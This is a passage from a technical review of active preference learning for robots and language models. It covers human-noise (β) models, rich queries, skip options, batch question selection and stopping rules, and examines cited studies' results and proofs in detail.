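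*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by telling people which reward to apply. In simulations, five answers for each of four assigned rewards were enough to estimate β for comparisons with an average error of 0.06. This calibration assumes that people apply an assigned reward as reliably as their own preferences, which is doubtful because someone following written instructions knows exactly what matters.

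### A second question can change the first answer

In the pilot by Basu and colleagues, β_c averaged 1.6 for comparisons asked alone and 5.65 for comparisons followed by a feature question. With a reward gap of one unit, these values imply 17 mistakes in 100 choices for comparisons asked alone and about one in 285 for those followed by a feature question.

This may be because the pairs in the rich queries were easier, as they differed in very few features, or because the feature question helped people compare. Participants' ratings support the second explanation. They gave an average of 6.0 out of 7 to the statement that answering feature questions had improved their ability to compare the trajectories.

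The first explanation needs more than a larger reward gap, because the Bradley–Terry formula already accounts for that. The chosen pairs had small overall feature differences, which under the formula should usually make them harder. If they were easier, it must be because people find two features simpler to weigh than seven, which the formula has no term for. β would then vary from pair to pair. Under the second explanation, β depends on what else the robot asks. The pilot involved only "a few real users", too few to show which explanation is right. A better test would show everyone the same pairs, with the feature question attached to a random half.

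Either way, a designer should not reuse a β_c estimated from plain comparisons for rich queries. The choice and the named feature may still be independent given the reward, but the probability of the choice is a different function of w and the pair than it is in plain comparisons.

The difference is large enough to affect the case for rich queries. In the running example, a plain comparison with β_c = 1.6 gives 0.35 bits. Adding a named feature with β_f = 3.8, the pilot's estimate, gives another 0.53 bits if the parts are independent. Raising β_c from 1.6 to 5.65 adds 0.62 bits without using the named feature. If the second explanation is right, asking "why?" could be worthwhile even if the robot ignored the reply.

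### When the assumed noise is wrong

Basu and colleagues then simulated people whose feature answers were more or less accurate than the robot's model assumed. The model used β_f = 2.5, deliberately below the estimated 3.8, while the true value ranged from zero (features named at random) to infinity (no mistakes). The robot's performance rose steadily with the true value. At zero it did about as well as with comparisons alone, and at infinity it learned much faster.

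Even useless answers did little harm, but the simulated people made no mistakes in their choices and the robot's model assumed this, so a wrongly named feature could never outweigh a choice. When choices are noisy, it can. Suppose someone with weights H1 correctly chooses A but names speed by mistake. With β_c = 1.6 and β_f = 2.5, the choice multiplies the odds of H1 by 5 and the named feature divides them by 12, so the probability of H1 falls from 0.5 to 0.29.

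Overestimating β is usually worse than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues point out that when a person makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under their true weights shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. In their simulated grid worlds, a robot that always assumed β = 1 did badly with people who were noisier than that. With more reliable people, its estimate of the reward was less accurate but its behaviour hardly suffered. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reported that, for demonstrations, slightly underestimating β appeared better than overestimating it.

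Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that underestimating β is harmless when the person never errs, because the true reward always remains among the best-fitting ones. The proof omits the denominator of the answer model, and its conclusion can fail, so the advice to err on the low side rests on the simulations. For example, people with weights (2, 1) and (3, 0) would both always choose the smoother option A, but a robot that assumes β = 1 gives that answer probability 0.731 under the first weights and 0.953 under the second. The weights (3, 0) therefore fit the answer better even if (2, 1) is true.

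That advice also applies better to interpreting answers than to choosing questions. In one of the group's simulations, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1), but the robot assumed β = 1 for both. It therefore asked for too many demonstrations, and using the correct β values to choose questions made a large difference. Even when all forms of feedback shared one β, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low and less informative when it was high. The rule of always starting with a demonstration therefore depends on how well the person can demonstrate.

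Seven people then gave both demonstrations and comparisons, with slippery controls that made demonstrating hard. Fitting β to each form of feedback improved learning from demonstrations and helped most when the robot chose between the two forms. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

### Letting people say "I don't know"

A person who cannot tell which feature decided their choice can guess or, if the robot allows it, skip the question. Basu and colleagues assumed that people skip when all the features seem about equally responsible:

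skip if 1/d − ε ≤ P(f | w, q) ≤ 1/d + ε for every feature f.

Their pilot gave ε = 0.066. With seven features, a person therefore skips if every feature's probability lies between 0.077 and 0.209. After a skip, the robot updates its belief from the choice alone.

They compared three arrangements in simulation, each with 40 queries and 100 repetitions.

| Arrangement | Final probability of the true weights | Final probability of all weights close to the true ones |
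|---|---|---|
| People must name a feature | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| People may skip, but the robot ignores this when choosing queries | 0.016 | 0.8 or 0.9 (the paper gives both) |
| People may skip, and the robot allows for it when choosing queries | 0.003 | 0.23 |

Allowing skips helped because it removed the noisiest answers. But predicting the skips made the robot learn far less, about as little as if it had never asked about features. All these figures come from a single true weight vector. The repetitions average out luck in the answers, but they don't test whether the pattern would hold for another person's weights.

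Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, their selection criterion, interacts badly with the skip model, and the arithmetic supports them. If a person skips the reason, there are only two possible answers, and the score cannot exceed 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If they name one of seven features, there are 14 possible answers, and the score can reach 1 − 1/14 = 0.93. A query can get a high score even when the reason is uninformative. Suppose the options are tied, nobody skips, and everyone, whatever their weights, names one feature with probability 0.21 and the other six with probability 0.132 each. The query scores 0.926, although its answer reveals nothing about the weights. A query with a perfectly informative choice scores at most 0.5 if everyone would skip the reason, so the robot gives up good comparisons to avoid skips.

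Volume removal can still work with some models of uncertain answers. Bıyık and colleagues included the "about equal" reply in both the selection and the update, and found that using it as evidence improved learning in three of four simulated tasks, with both volume removal and information gain. Their model treats "about equal" as one more answer with its own probability. The skip model instead switches between two sets of answers, and the robot does not use the skip itself as evidence. In the running example, someone with weights (1, 1) would skip and someone with H1 or H2 would not, so a skip is strong evidence for (1, 1).

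A better design would give "I don't know" a smoothly varying probability, update the belief when the person gives that answer, and select queries by information gain. No one has tested this for rich queries. Until someone does, the results favour offering the skip button but ignoring it when scoring queries.

### Differences that people do not notice

A single β for each answer part still assumes that people pay equal attention to every question. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates two reasons why people might split evenly between A and B. The options may be almost equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to see. In the model, the log-odds of choosing A are

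η_q + β_q × (reward of A − reward of B)

where β_q measures attention to query q and η_q is any habit of favouring one side. A small β_q and a small reward gap have the same effect on the choices, so no number of choices can separate them without further assumptions.

Ignoring β_q merely rescales the reward if β_q is the same for every pair, but the learned ranking can be wrong if β_q varies. Suppose three trajectories A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is obvious, so 88 per cent of people choose B. A's advantages are subtle, so only 60 per cent choose A over B and 60 per cent choose A over C. The majority prefers the better trajectory in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks B above A, because B's easy win over C raises B's fitted reward.

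Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on a public comparison site. No single set of scores could fit 4.2 per cent of the variation in the votes, more than the 2.5 per cent expected by chance (p = 0.008). Uneven attention could cause this excess, but so could pooling the votes of people with different tastes.

When attention is low, the information in an answer grows with the square of β_q, so doubling attention provides about as much information as collecting four times as many answers. Choosing better pairs doesn't help if people still fail to notice the difference between the options.

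### A flat belief about neglected features

Demonstrations have the same problem with individual features, because a feature the teacher neglects can look like one the teacher does not care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* models this by giving each feature its own coefficient β_i. The demonstrations then depend only on the products β_i w_i, and a product is near zero whether the teacher neglects the feature (β_i near zero) or does not care about it (w_i near zero).

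The robot looks for neglected features by comparing how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the demonstrator either pursues or ignores it. A language model supplies a prior about which features matter for the task. The robot then asks for more demonstrations that focus on the features that may have been neglected.

In a later paper, Merker and colleagues replace these extra demonstrations with comparisons. They summarise the belief from the demonstrations as a bell-shaped distribution and then edit it. For well-taught features, they keep the mean and spread. For neglected features, they make the belief flat, so that it favours no weight within the permitted range. For features the language model judges irrelevant, they centre the belief on zero and narrow it, but less so if ten repeated judgements disagree. They call the result an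 informed prior. Most of the remaining uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so ordinary information gain selects questions about them.

They tested this with a simulated arm carrying either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each task had four relevant features and four distractors, and the demonstrations neglected one or two of the relevant ones. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the informed prior produced 13.0 per cent more reward than standard selection after five queries and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four queries.

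In another version, the only change was to narrow the belief about irrelevant features, and the improvement was smaller. Keeping the original belief but choosing questions about the neglected features also did worse than the informed prior. The unedited bell-shaped summary did worse than standard selection. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding misleading evidence, which otherwise takes several answers to overturn.

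If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one and discards the evidence about it, it loses a good estimate. Its behaviour then starts out worse and improves only as new answers replace that evidence.

### Telling people what to look at

The second half of the method is the explanation described earlier, which asks the person to focus on the neglected feature. The robot sets β to zero for all the other features.

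Merker and colleagues tested the prior and the explanation, separately and together, on 12 people, who each tried all four combinations in the coffee task. Participants answered ten queries for each of two neglected features. The prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and they helped by similar amounts when used alone. Together, they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002 for the interaction). This makes sense because the prior directs the questions to the neglected feature and the explanation directs the person's attention to it.

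The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the average workload score from about 25 to about 17 out of 100, but people did not clearly prefer having it. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

The study probably shows the method at its best. The researchers told participants the task's four objectives and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test people's own preferences or errors in the diagnosis. Within those limits, the effects were large and consistent for such a small group.

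In simulation, guided answers eventually made the learned reward worse when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. When the demonstrations had neglected two, explanations made little difference. Standard selection plateaued at a lower level with explanations than it reached without them.

Merker and colleagues trace the decline to the limit on the length of w. As the answers raise the neglected feature's weight from zero, the other weights have to shrink. Suppose the true weights for smoothness and speed are 0.8 and 0.6, and the robot learned the 0.8 correctly from demonstrations. If its estimate for speed rises to 0.9, the limit of 1 leaves at most 0.44 for smoothness. Answers about speed alone cannot correct this, because a person who looks only at speed and makes no mistakes always picks the faster option, whether the weight of speed is 0.1 or 0.9. With two neglected features,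 the answers at least show how the person trades one against the other, which may be why the decline did not appear there.

### Setting the noise and broadening attention

A fixed β is reasonable for a first prototype or when the robot will ask only a few questions. The designer should set it somewhat low, and lower for the named feature than for the choice if people seem less sure of their reasons. When all the answers share one β, an error in β mainly affects the scale of the weights. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) divides the fitted weights by an estimated β, so an error in that estimate doesn't change their ratios. With rich queries, an error in one of the two βs also changes how much the choice counts relative to the reason, which can change the ratios.

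If many people will use the robot, a pilot is worth the effort. It should use the same screens, selection algorithm and combination of questions as the final system, since the values of 1.6 and 5.65 show how much these may matter.

A robot can also infer β while it learns w, if it fixes the length of w. Inconsistent answers are evidence about β even when the robot doesn't know which ones are right. If someone answers ten near-identical pairs and chooses the smoother option eight times, β is probably about 1.4 under H1, while under H2 that record is very unlikely at any positive β.

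Bıyık and colleagues describe two ways to select questions when such a noise parameter is unknown. The robot can score each question by how much it would reveal about w alone, averaged over the possible noise levels, but this requires a separate set of weight samples for each level. It can also score questions by how much they would reveal about w and the noise together, which is faster but uses some questions to learn the noise. They tested the faster version on δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive, with 100 simulated people. The robot learned more slowly when it didn't know δ, but it still did better than with strict comparisons.

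When several people answer queries about one shared reward, *Relatively Rational* estimates each person's reliability, β, together with the reward. If the scale of the reward is not fixed, one can infer from the answers that one person is twice as reliable as another, but not the value of either person's β.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) goes further and sets β separately for each answer. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the chosen response, and a higher estimate lowers β. This made language models less likely to prefer biased responses, even when simulated annotators had favoured such responses three times out of four. The method suits data already collected, but it does not give a robot an answer model for choosing questions. Because β depends on the answer, the probabilities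 of the possible answers need not add up to 1. For example, if the reward gap is 1, and β is 1 when the person picks the better option and 0.2 when they pick the worse one, the two probabilities are 0.731 and 0.450, which add up to 1.181.

Merker and colleagues leave the question of how to broaden attention to future work. Their results suggest naming the neglected feature for the first few queries, then asking the person to weigh it against one well-taught feature, and finally dropping the instruction. The robot could move to the second step once it is confident of the sign of the neglected feature's weight, because further answers about that feature alone would add little. Broadening attention is less urgent when two features are neglected. A pilot would have to measure β under each instruction and check that people change what they look at when the instruction changes.

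## Producing questions fast enough

A robot can only use these methods if it finds each question before the person loses patience, and several participants in Palan and colleagues' study complained about the wait. To choose a question, the robot has to draw sample weights from its belief and use them to score candidate queries. Both steps can be slow, and scoring takes longer when a question has several answer parts.

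### Drawing samples from the belief

For any single w, the robot can multiply the starting belief by the probability of every answer so far. Turning the result into a probability would mean dividing by the total over all possible weights, which is rarely possible to calculate when the weights are continuous. Metropolis–Hastings sampling avoids this total:

1. Start at some w.
2. Take a small random step to a proposed w′.
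3. Calculate r = b(w′)/b(w), in which the unknown total cancels.
4. Move to w′ if r is at least 1. Otherwise, move there with probability r.
5. Record the current position, whether or not it has changed, and go back to step 2.

Over many steps, the sampler visits each region in proportion to its probability. In the running example, one answer of "A" makes H1 e times as probable as H2. If the sampler always proposes the other candidate, it accepts every move from H2 to H1 but accepts the reverse move with probability 1/e = 0.368. It therefore spends 73.1 per cent of its time at H1, the probability Bayes' rule gives.

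In their work on batches, Biyik and colleagues drew 1,000 samples this way, using a version that adapts its steps to the samples already drawn. Each step uses the probabilities of all earlier answers, so sampling gets slower as answers accumulate. To speed up sampling, they replaced the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's answer with min(1, exp(x)), where x is the reward gap in favour of the chosen option.

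This shortcut leaves the odds between H1 and H2 unchanged in the running example, but it loses information in other cases. After the answer "A", the Bradley–Terry formula gives the weights (3, 0) a higher value than (2, 1), but the shortcut gives both a value of 1, so the answer no longer helps to separate them.

### Searching a pool or designing trajectories

Sadigh and colleagues' program designed both trajectories from scratch for every question. For an arm with seven joints and a motion of 20 time steps, the program must choose 2 × 20 × 7 = 280 numbers, plus the starting state. The search can also stop at a mediocre question when small changes no longer improve it. Biyik and colleagues found that this approach learned poorly in spacecraft landing and object tossing, and was too slow to use for the Fetch arm.

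The alternative is to generate a pool of trajectories beforehand and score pairs of them. A thousand trajectories give 499,500 pairs, and doubling the number of trajectories roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The robot then has to calculate

pairs × weight samples × possible answers

probabilities for each question. The last factor grows quickly when the robot asks for more than a choice. The table assumes 500,000 pairs, 1,000 samples and seven features.

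| Question | Possible answers | Probabilities to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 1 billion |
| Comparison with "about equal" | 3 | 1.5 billion |
| Comparison and named feature | 2 × 7 = 14 | 7 billion |
| The same, with "I don't know" for the feature | 2 × 8 = 16 | 8 billion |
| Comparison and a preference on every feature | 2 × 2⁷ = 256 | 128 billion |

Treating the choice and the named feature as independent given the reward saves only part of this work. For each weight sample, the robot can calculate two choice probabilities and seven feature probabilities, then multiply them. But the choice and feature are no longer independent once the robot averages over its samples, so it still needs all 14 products to find the entropy of the answer. A smaller pool saves more work: with Basu and colleagues' 7,000 candidates, choosing a rich query requires 98 million probabilities, a tenth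 of what a plain comparison requires with the large pool.

### Ten questions at a time

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduced the waiting by selecting several questions at once. The robot samples its belief and scores the pool only once for every ten questions it asks. Several people who share the same preferences can also answer questions from the batch at the same time.

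Taking the ten highest-scoring questions works badly. A question's score changes smoothly with ΔΦ, so in a large pool the best question has many near-copies that score almost as well. Suppose the robot is unsure about smoothness versus speed, as before, and equally but independently unsure about the trade-off between two other features. The pool has ten questions with a reward gap of 1 unit on the first trade-off, and ten with a gap of 0.99 on the second. The ten highest-scoring questions all concern the first trade-off, so although their separate scores add up to 1.6 bits, together they provide only 0.78. Five questions on each trade-off would provide about 1.1 bits.

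Finding the best batch exactly is computationally infeasible. Even after the robot narrows the pool to its 200 highest-scoring questions, there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick ten of them. Each batch of ten comparisons also has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a batch of ten rich queries with seven features has 14¹⁰, or about 289 billion.

Bıyık and Sadigh's best shortcut was successive elimination. The robot finds the two questions among the 200 whose feature differences are closest, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain. The later paper by Biyik and colleagues introduced a method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. It first measures how similar two questions are:

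S_ij = exp(−|ΔΦ_i − ΔΦ_j|² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how close two questions must be to count as similar. A matrix L then combines this similarity with the information gains g_i and g_j. In its simplest form, L_ij = g_i S_ij g_j, and the value of a batch is the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its questions. For two questions, this is

g₁² g₂² (1 − S₁₂²).

If the second question is as informative as the first but has a similarity of 0.99 to it, the last factor is 0.02. Replacing the second question with one that is half as informative but has a similarity of 0.1 would make the batch about 12 times as valuable. The robot builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that raises the determinant most.

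In both methods as written, a question counts as very different from the same question in the opposite order, because swapping the two trajectories reverses the sign of ΔΦ. A designer can mostly avoid this problem by ordering every pair the same way, for instance with the smoother option first.

In simulations with 100 different reward functions, the determinant method learned fastest in four of five tasks and successive elimination in the fifth. Taking the top ten came last or tied for last in every task.

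### What batches cost in questions

Designing one question at a time took an average of 36 to 146 seconds per question, depending on the task. With batches, the average was about 3 seconds. In the 2018 paper, the averages were 79 to 189 seconds and about 4 to 5 seconds. These comparisons combine two changes, batching and choosing trajectories from a pool instead of designing new ones. A batch of ten took about 30 seconds, mostly for work that a robot choosing single questions from the same pool would have to repeat for each question. In the driving task, where designing one question at a time took 36 seconds per question, most of the saving therefore probably came from batching.

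The drawback is that the tenth question in a batch is chosen without the answers to the first nine. In a simple mathematical test where designing trajectories was easy, Bıyık and Sadigh found that choosing questions one at a time required fewer questions than any batch method. Their theoretical guarantee is also weak. With batches of b questions, it allows for b times as many questions as one-at-a-time selection, because the proof assumes that the robot learns from only one question in each batch.

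Whether selection saves time overall depends on how long people take to answer. If an answer takes 10 seconds and a random question is available immediately, a method that takes 3 seconds to select each question must reduce the number of questions by 23 per cent to break even. A method that takes 36 seconds must reduce it by 78 per cent.

Ten people also taught the driving and tossing simulations, answering 150 batched questions for each. The robot drove sensibly after about 70 answers and tossed well after about 100. This shows that batches work with real, inconsistent answers. It doesn't show how they compare with other methods, because the participants used only one method. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, because the early answers change the belief most.

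### Changing the scene as well as the motion

A pool can also lack good questions. If the smoothest route through a kitchen is also the fastest, people with weights H1 and H2 would both choose it, and comparing their favourite routes would reveal nothing. Moving a chair into that route could force a choice between a smooth detour and a fast one.

CRED, the algorithm from *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, makes such changes in simulation, and Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, extended the tests to people. For a given scene, the algorithm draws weights from the belief, keeps a varied subset and finds the best trajectory for each. It then scores every pair of these trajectories by information gain. An outer search changes the scene and repeats the process. To avoid trying every scene, it fits a statistical model to the scores so far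 and next tries the scene with the highest

predicted score + κ × uncertainty of the prediction

where κ controls how willing the search is to explore.

In the 2025 tests on grids and street maps, the algorithm reached the true reward within 15 questions. Choosing from a pool of random trajectories took about 25 in the runs where it succeeded. The 2026 paper used a delivery robot that weighs the length of a route against surfaces such as grass and asphalt. The final correlation between the learned and true rewards of various routes averaged 0.906 across 10 simulated users. The paper also reports that navigation took around 16 questions to pass 0.95, which is inconsistent with a final average of 0.906.

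Choosing scenes carefully was not always necessary. In the navigation simulation, CRED beat every alternative except random trajectories in random scenes. These trajectories did not have to reach the destination, so their features varied more.

People found such wandering routes harder to judge. Tung and colleagues had 25 people answer six questions for each method in each task. In navigation, the median correlation was 0.78 with CRED, 0.57 with random trajectories in random scenes, and 0.38 with a method that varies the best trajectory under the current estimate. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier, rating them 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 and 5 for the other two methods. The researchers had told participants which surfaces to avoid, so the study tests how well the robot recovers a stated preference from very few answers.

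The method requires more computation for each question. With 20 candidate scenes and 10 weight vectors for each, it would have to solve 200 planning problems before asking a question. A computer can solve many of these in parallel, but the method suits route maps better than robot arms for which a single plan takes seconds. The person must also be able to judge a scene from a picture, because the robot cannot rearrange a real kitchen for every question.

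### Questions that never seem to improve

Someone teaching a robot usually expects its suggestions to get better. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving through Interaction* that choosing queries by information gain can prevent this, because it favours options that score equally under the robot's current reward estimate but have very different features.

Suppose each feature is measured from its average, the feature totals can lie anywhere within a circle of radius 1, and the robot has correctly learned w = (0.8, 0.6). The best trajectory has feature totals (0.8, 0.6) and a reward of 1. The two tied trajectories that are farthest apart have feature totals (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and each has a reward of 0. As the robot's estimate improves, the true rewards of such pairs get closer to zero, so the person keeps seeing mediocre behaviour even though the robot has learned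 what they want.

Dennler and colleagues' alternative, CMA-ES-IG, builds on the optimisation method CMA-ES. The robot draws trajectories from a bell-shaped distribution over features, the person ranks them, and the distribution moves towards those ranked highest. Ordinary CMA-ES often shows people options that are too similar to rank reliably. CMA-ES-IG draws many samples, groups them into as many clusters as there are options to show, and shows the centre of each cluster. It uses the spread between clusters as a substitute for information gain, the "IG" in its name, which it never calculates. A cluster's centre may not match any feasible motion, so in the simulated robot tasks the program used the nearest trajectory in a stored collection.

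The researchers simulated 100 users, each ranking four options 30 times. The table shows alignment with the true weights, averaged over the whole interaction, and the time needed to produce a question.

| Features | Alignment, information gain | Alignment, CMA-ES-IG | Time, information gain | Time, CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.882 | 0.418 s | 0.004 s |
| 8 | 0.849 | 0.810 | 0.805 s | 0.004 s |
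| 16 | 0.606 | 0.718 | 2.287 s | 0.004 s |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.517 | 6.256 s | 0.005 s |

Information gain was more accurate with few features, while CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with many. CMA-ES-IG showed options with higher rewards in every case. In four simulated robot tasks with four features each, information gain was again slightly more accurate. The paper reports that the two methods' accuracies were within 0.03 of each other in every task, but its figures for choosing a robot's voice are 0.852 and 0.801, a gap of 0.05.

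Fourteen people then taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make expressive gestures. Their ratings of how well the robot seemed to adapt were 5.2 out of 8 for CMA-ES-IG and 4.5 for information gain. The two methods did not differ significantly in ease of use. When participants ranked the three methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), the averages were 1.48 for CMA-ES-IG, 0.89 for ordinary CMA-ES and 0.63 for information gain.

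Information gain came last in the ratings even though participants could press a button at any time to see the robot's estimate of the best trajectory, so their complaint seems to be about the questions themselves, at least for people who seldom pressed it. But these ratings measure satisfaction, not how accurately the robot learned. For a robot with a few known features, a reasonable compromise would be to use information gain for the first questions and switch to better-looking options later, though none of these studies tested that.

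### Rewards with thousands of parameters

To describe a bell-shaped belief over a neural network with 5,000 parameters, the robot would need a matrix of 25 million numbers showing how uncertain the parameters are and how their errors relate. PreferenceEKF, the algorithm from *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, needs only 40,000, because it limits the belief to 200 directions. It describes the full set of parameters as

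θ = θ₀ + Az

where θ₀ is the network after an initial fit to eight answers, z is a list of 200 numbers, and A converts changes in z into changes in the network. To score a question, the robot samples z and reconstructs a network from each sample.

After each answer, the algorithm updates its belief with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking an uncertain quantity from noisy measurements. The filter approximates the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate and treats errors in the answers as bell-shaped noise. Each update uses only the newest answer, whereas the rival methods retrain on every answer so far.

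The straight-line approximation makes the filter respond weakly when a confident prediction turns out to be wrong, because the slope of the curve is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the answer. The slope is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p = 0.99. The weak response limits the effect of careless answers but could also make the filter slow to correct its mistakes.

The main tests used 12 datasets of recorded behaviour from simulated robots that walked, twirled a pen or moved through mazes. The algorithm asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and simulated people got roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the answers wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted preferences better than three of the four rival methods and about as well as the fourth, which took 780 minutes compared with 12 minutes for PreferenceEKF.

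Active selection contributed little to this success; a better way of representing and updating the belief mattered more. On a measure of how quickly predictions improved, PreferenceEKF scored only 0.01 higher with selected questions than with random ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.077). Selection gained 0.12 for an ensemble, which trains several separate networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. But when both methods used selected questions, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05, so with random questions it would still have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with selected ones.

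When the researchers used real preference labels from many people, no method did better with selected questions than with random ones, and all predicted the labels poorly. The researchers suggest that the labellers had different preferences, which a belief with a single peak cannot represent. In tests with simulated answers, the choice of method also had little effect on the robot's final behaviour.

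### Comparisons for language models

Developers who train language models from human feedback face a similar problem, with pairs of written responses instead of trajectories. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat the last layer of a reward model as a weighted sum of features and select the batch with the largest value of

det Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) ΔΦ_i ΔΦ_iᵀ

where p_i is the predicted probability that the first response in pair i wins. This rewards pairs whose responses differ a lot in their features but whose winner is hard to predict. It also discourages repetition. With two features and p = 0.5, asking about ΔΦ = (1, −1) twice gives a determinant of 0, while asking about (1, −1) and (1, 1) gives 0.25. For a bell-shaped belief, adding the same quantity for earlier answers before taking the determinant makes the rule equivalent to minimising entropy.

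Shen and colleagues compared eight scoring rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Classical rules applied to the last layer gave the strongest and most stable results. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made the labels even more useful.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage for a different selection rule. The study used online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons of its own responses, without a separate reward model. Selecting pairs instead of drawing them at random did not consistently raise the trained model's win rate against the original, as decided by a judge, in tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following. It also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest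 that random samples worked well because the model's own responses were already informative enough.

Active selection did help in one fragile case, when training a small model, Gemma-2B, to be harmless. Random selection lowered the model's average score on general ability tests by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection hardly changed it. The drop came from a few runs with random selection that collapsed, so the averages varied widely.

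These results provide little evidence about information gain, because the selection rule did nearly the opposite of maximizing it. The rule first chose prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, then pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, whose winner the model could already predict with confidence. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and other AI models provided all the labels. Such labels are cheap, so asking for fewer of them saved little. Spending time to choose each question is more worthwhile when a person must watch two robot motions for every answer.

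## Deciding when to stop and checking the result

Each question takes some of the person's time, and the robot usually learns less from later questions than from earlier ones. The robot needs a rule for when to stop asking, and its designer needs a way to check what it has learned.

### The stopping rule

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues give every query a cost in bits. The robot looks for the query with the highest value of

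I(q) − cost(q)

and stops when even that value is negative. In the running example with β = 1, suppose that the robot can only ask comparisons between a smoother option A and a faster option B, and that each one costs 0.1 bits. What matters is the lead, meaning how many more times the person has chosen one option than the other.

| Lead | Probability of the favoured weights | Information gain of the next comparison (bits) |
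|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.030 |

The robot stops at a lead of two, after 3.3 questions on average, and favours the right weights 88 per cent of the time. If the penalty for each comparison were 0.05 bits instead, it would stop at a lead of three, after 5.9 questions on average, and favour the right weights 95 per cent of the time.

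The proof that this rule is optimal has two cases. If the best available query has a negative net value, stopping is better than asking n more questions. The chain rule splits the total information from those questions into the gain from the first answer, the gain from the second given the first, and so on. Because of diminishing returns, each gain is at most what the same question would yield if the robot asked it now. The total net value is therefore at most n times the best net value now, which is negative. If the best query has a positive net value, asking it is better on average than stopping.

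Diminishing returns depend on successive answers being conditionally independent given the reward. If they are not, a question that isn't worth asking now may become worth asking after another answer, so the robot may stop too soon.

The proof has another gap. It assumes the later questions are fixed in advance, but a real robot chooses each one after hearing the last answer. Suppose a person cares about only one feature, smoothness or speed, and may want either more or less of it, with all four possibilities equally likely. Every available pair differs in just one feature. The person makes no mistakes, but guesses when a pair differs only in the feature they don't care about. Asking which feature matters gives 1 bit and costs 1.1, while a comparison gives 0.5 bits and costs 0.6. Both have a net value of −0.1, so the robot stops. But if it had asked which feature matters and then asked the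 person to compare a pair that differs in that feature, it would have gained 2 bits at a total cost of 1.7, for a net value of 0.3.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in their journal paper that information gain lacks the adaptive form of diminishing returns, but they keep the stopping theorem and its proof. The stopping rule is a sensible approximation for a robot that adapts its questions, but it comes without a guarantee.

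Any error in the answer model also affects the stopping rule. If the robot assumes β = 5 for a person whose true β is 1, it stops after one comparison because it calculates a 99.3 per cent chance of being right, when the true chance is 73.1 per cent.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on simulated users in four tasks. They first set the cost using 100 other simulated users, looking for the point where three successive alignment scores fell within 0.02 of one another. With that cost, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. Setting the cost this way requires the true weights, so a designer can do it only in simulation. The group's user studies did not test the rule, because participants answered a fixed number of questions.

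One of the costs in these tests was lower for pairs that differ mainly in one feature, since such pairs may be easier to interpret:

cost(q) = c₀ − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference).

The constant c₀ in this formula should be large enough to keep every cost positive. Information gain is never negative, so a robot with a negative-cost question available would never stop. The formula also works poorly for rich queries, because when two trajectories differ in only one feature, the person's reason is already obvious.

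### Pricing a question with two parts

The simplest penalty for a question is proportional to the time it takes. Suppose a comparison takes 20 seconds and has a penalty of 0.1 bits, or 0.005 bits per second. If naming a feature takes another 10 seconds, a rich query, which includes both, has a penalty of 0.15 bits.

| Question | Cost | Net value if the parts are independent | Net value if the reason follows from the choice |
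|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Rich query | 0.15 | 0.137 | 0.010 |

Asking for the reason is worthwhile only if it adds more information beyond the choice than the 0.05-bit penalty for asking. In this example, the reason adds 0.127 bits if the choice and the reason are independent given the reward, but nothing under the strict dependent model.

Assuming independence can also make the robot stop too early. After one answer of "A, smoothness", the robot gives H1 a probability of 0.881. It then expects 0.130 bits from another rich query and 0.069 from another comparison. Each is below the minimum needed to justify that type of query, so it stops. If the reason merely followed from the choice, the correct probability would be 0.731, and another comparison would still be justified.

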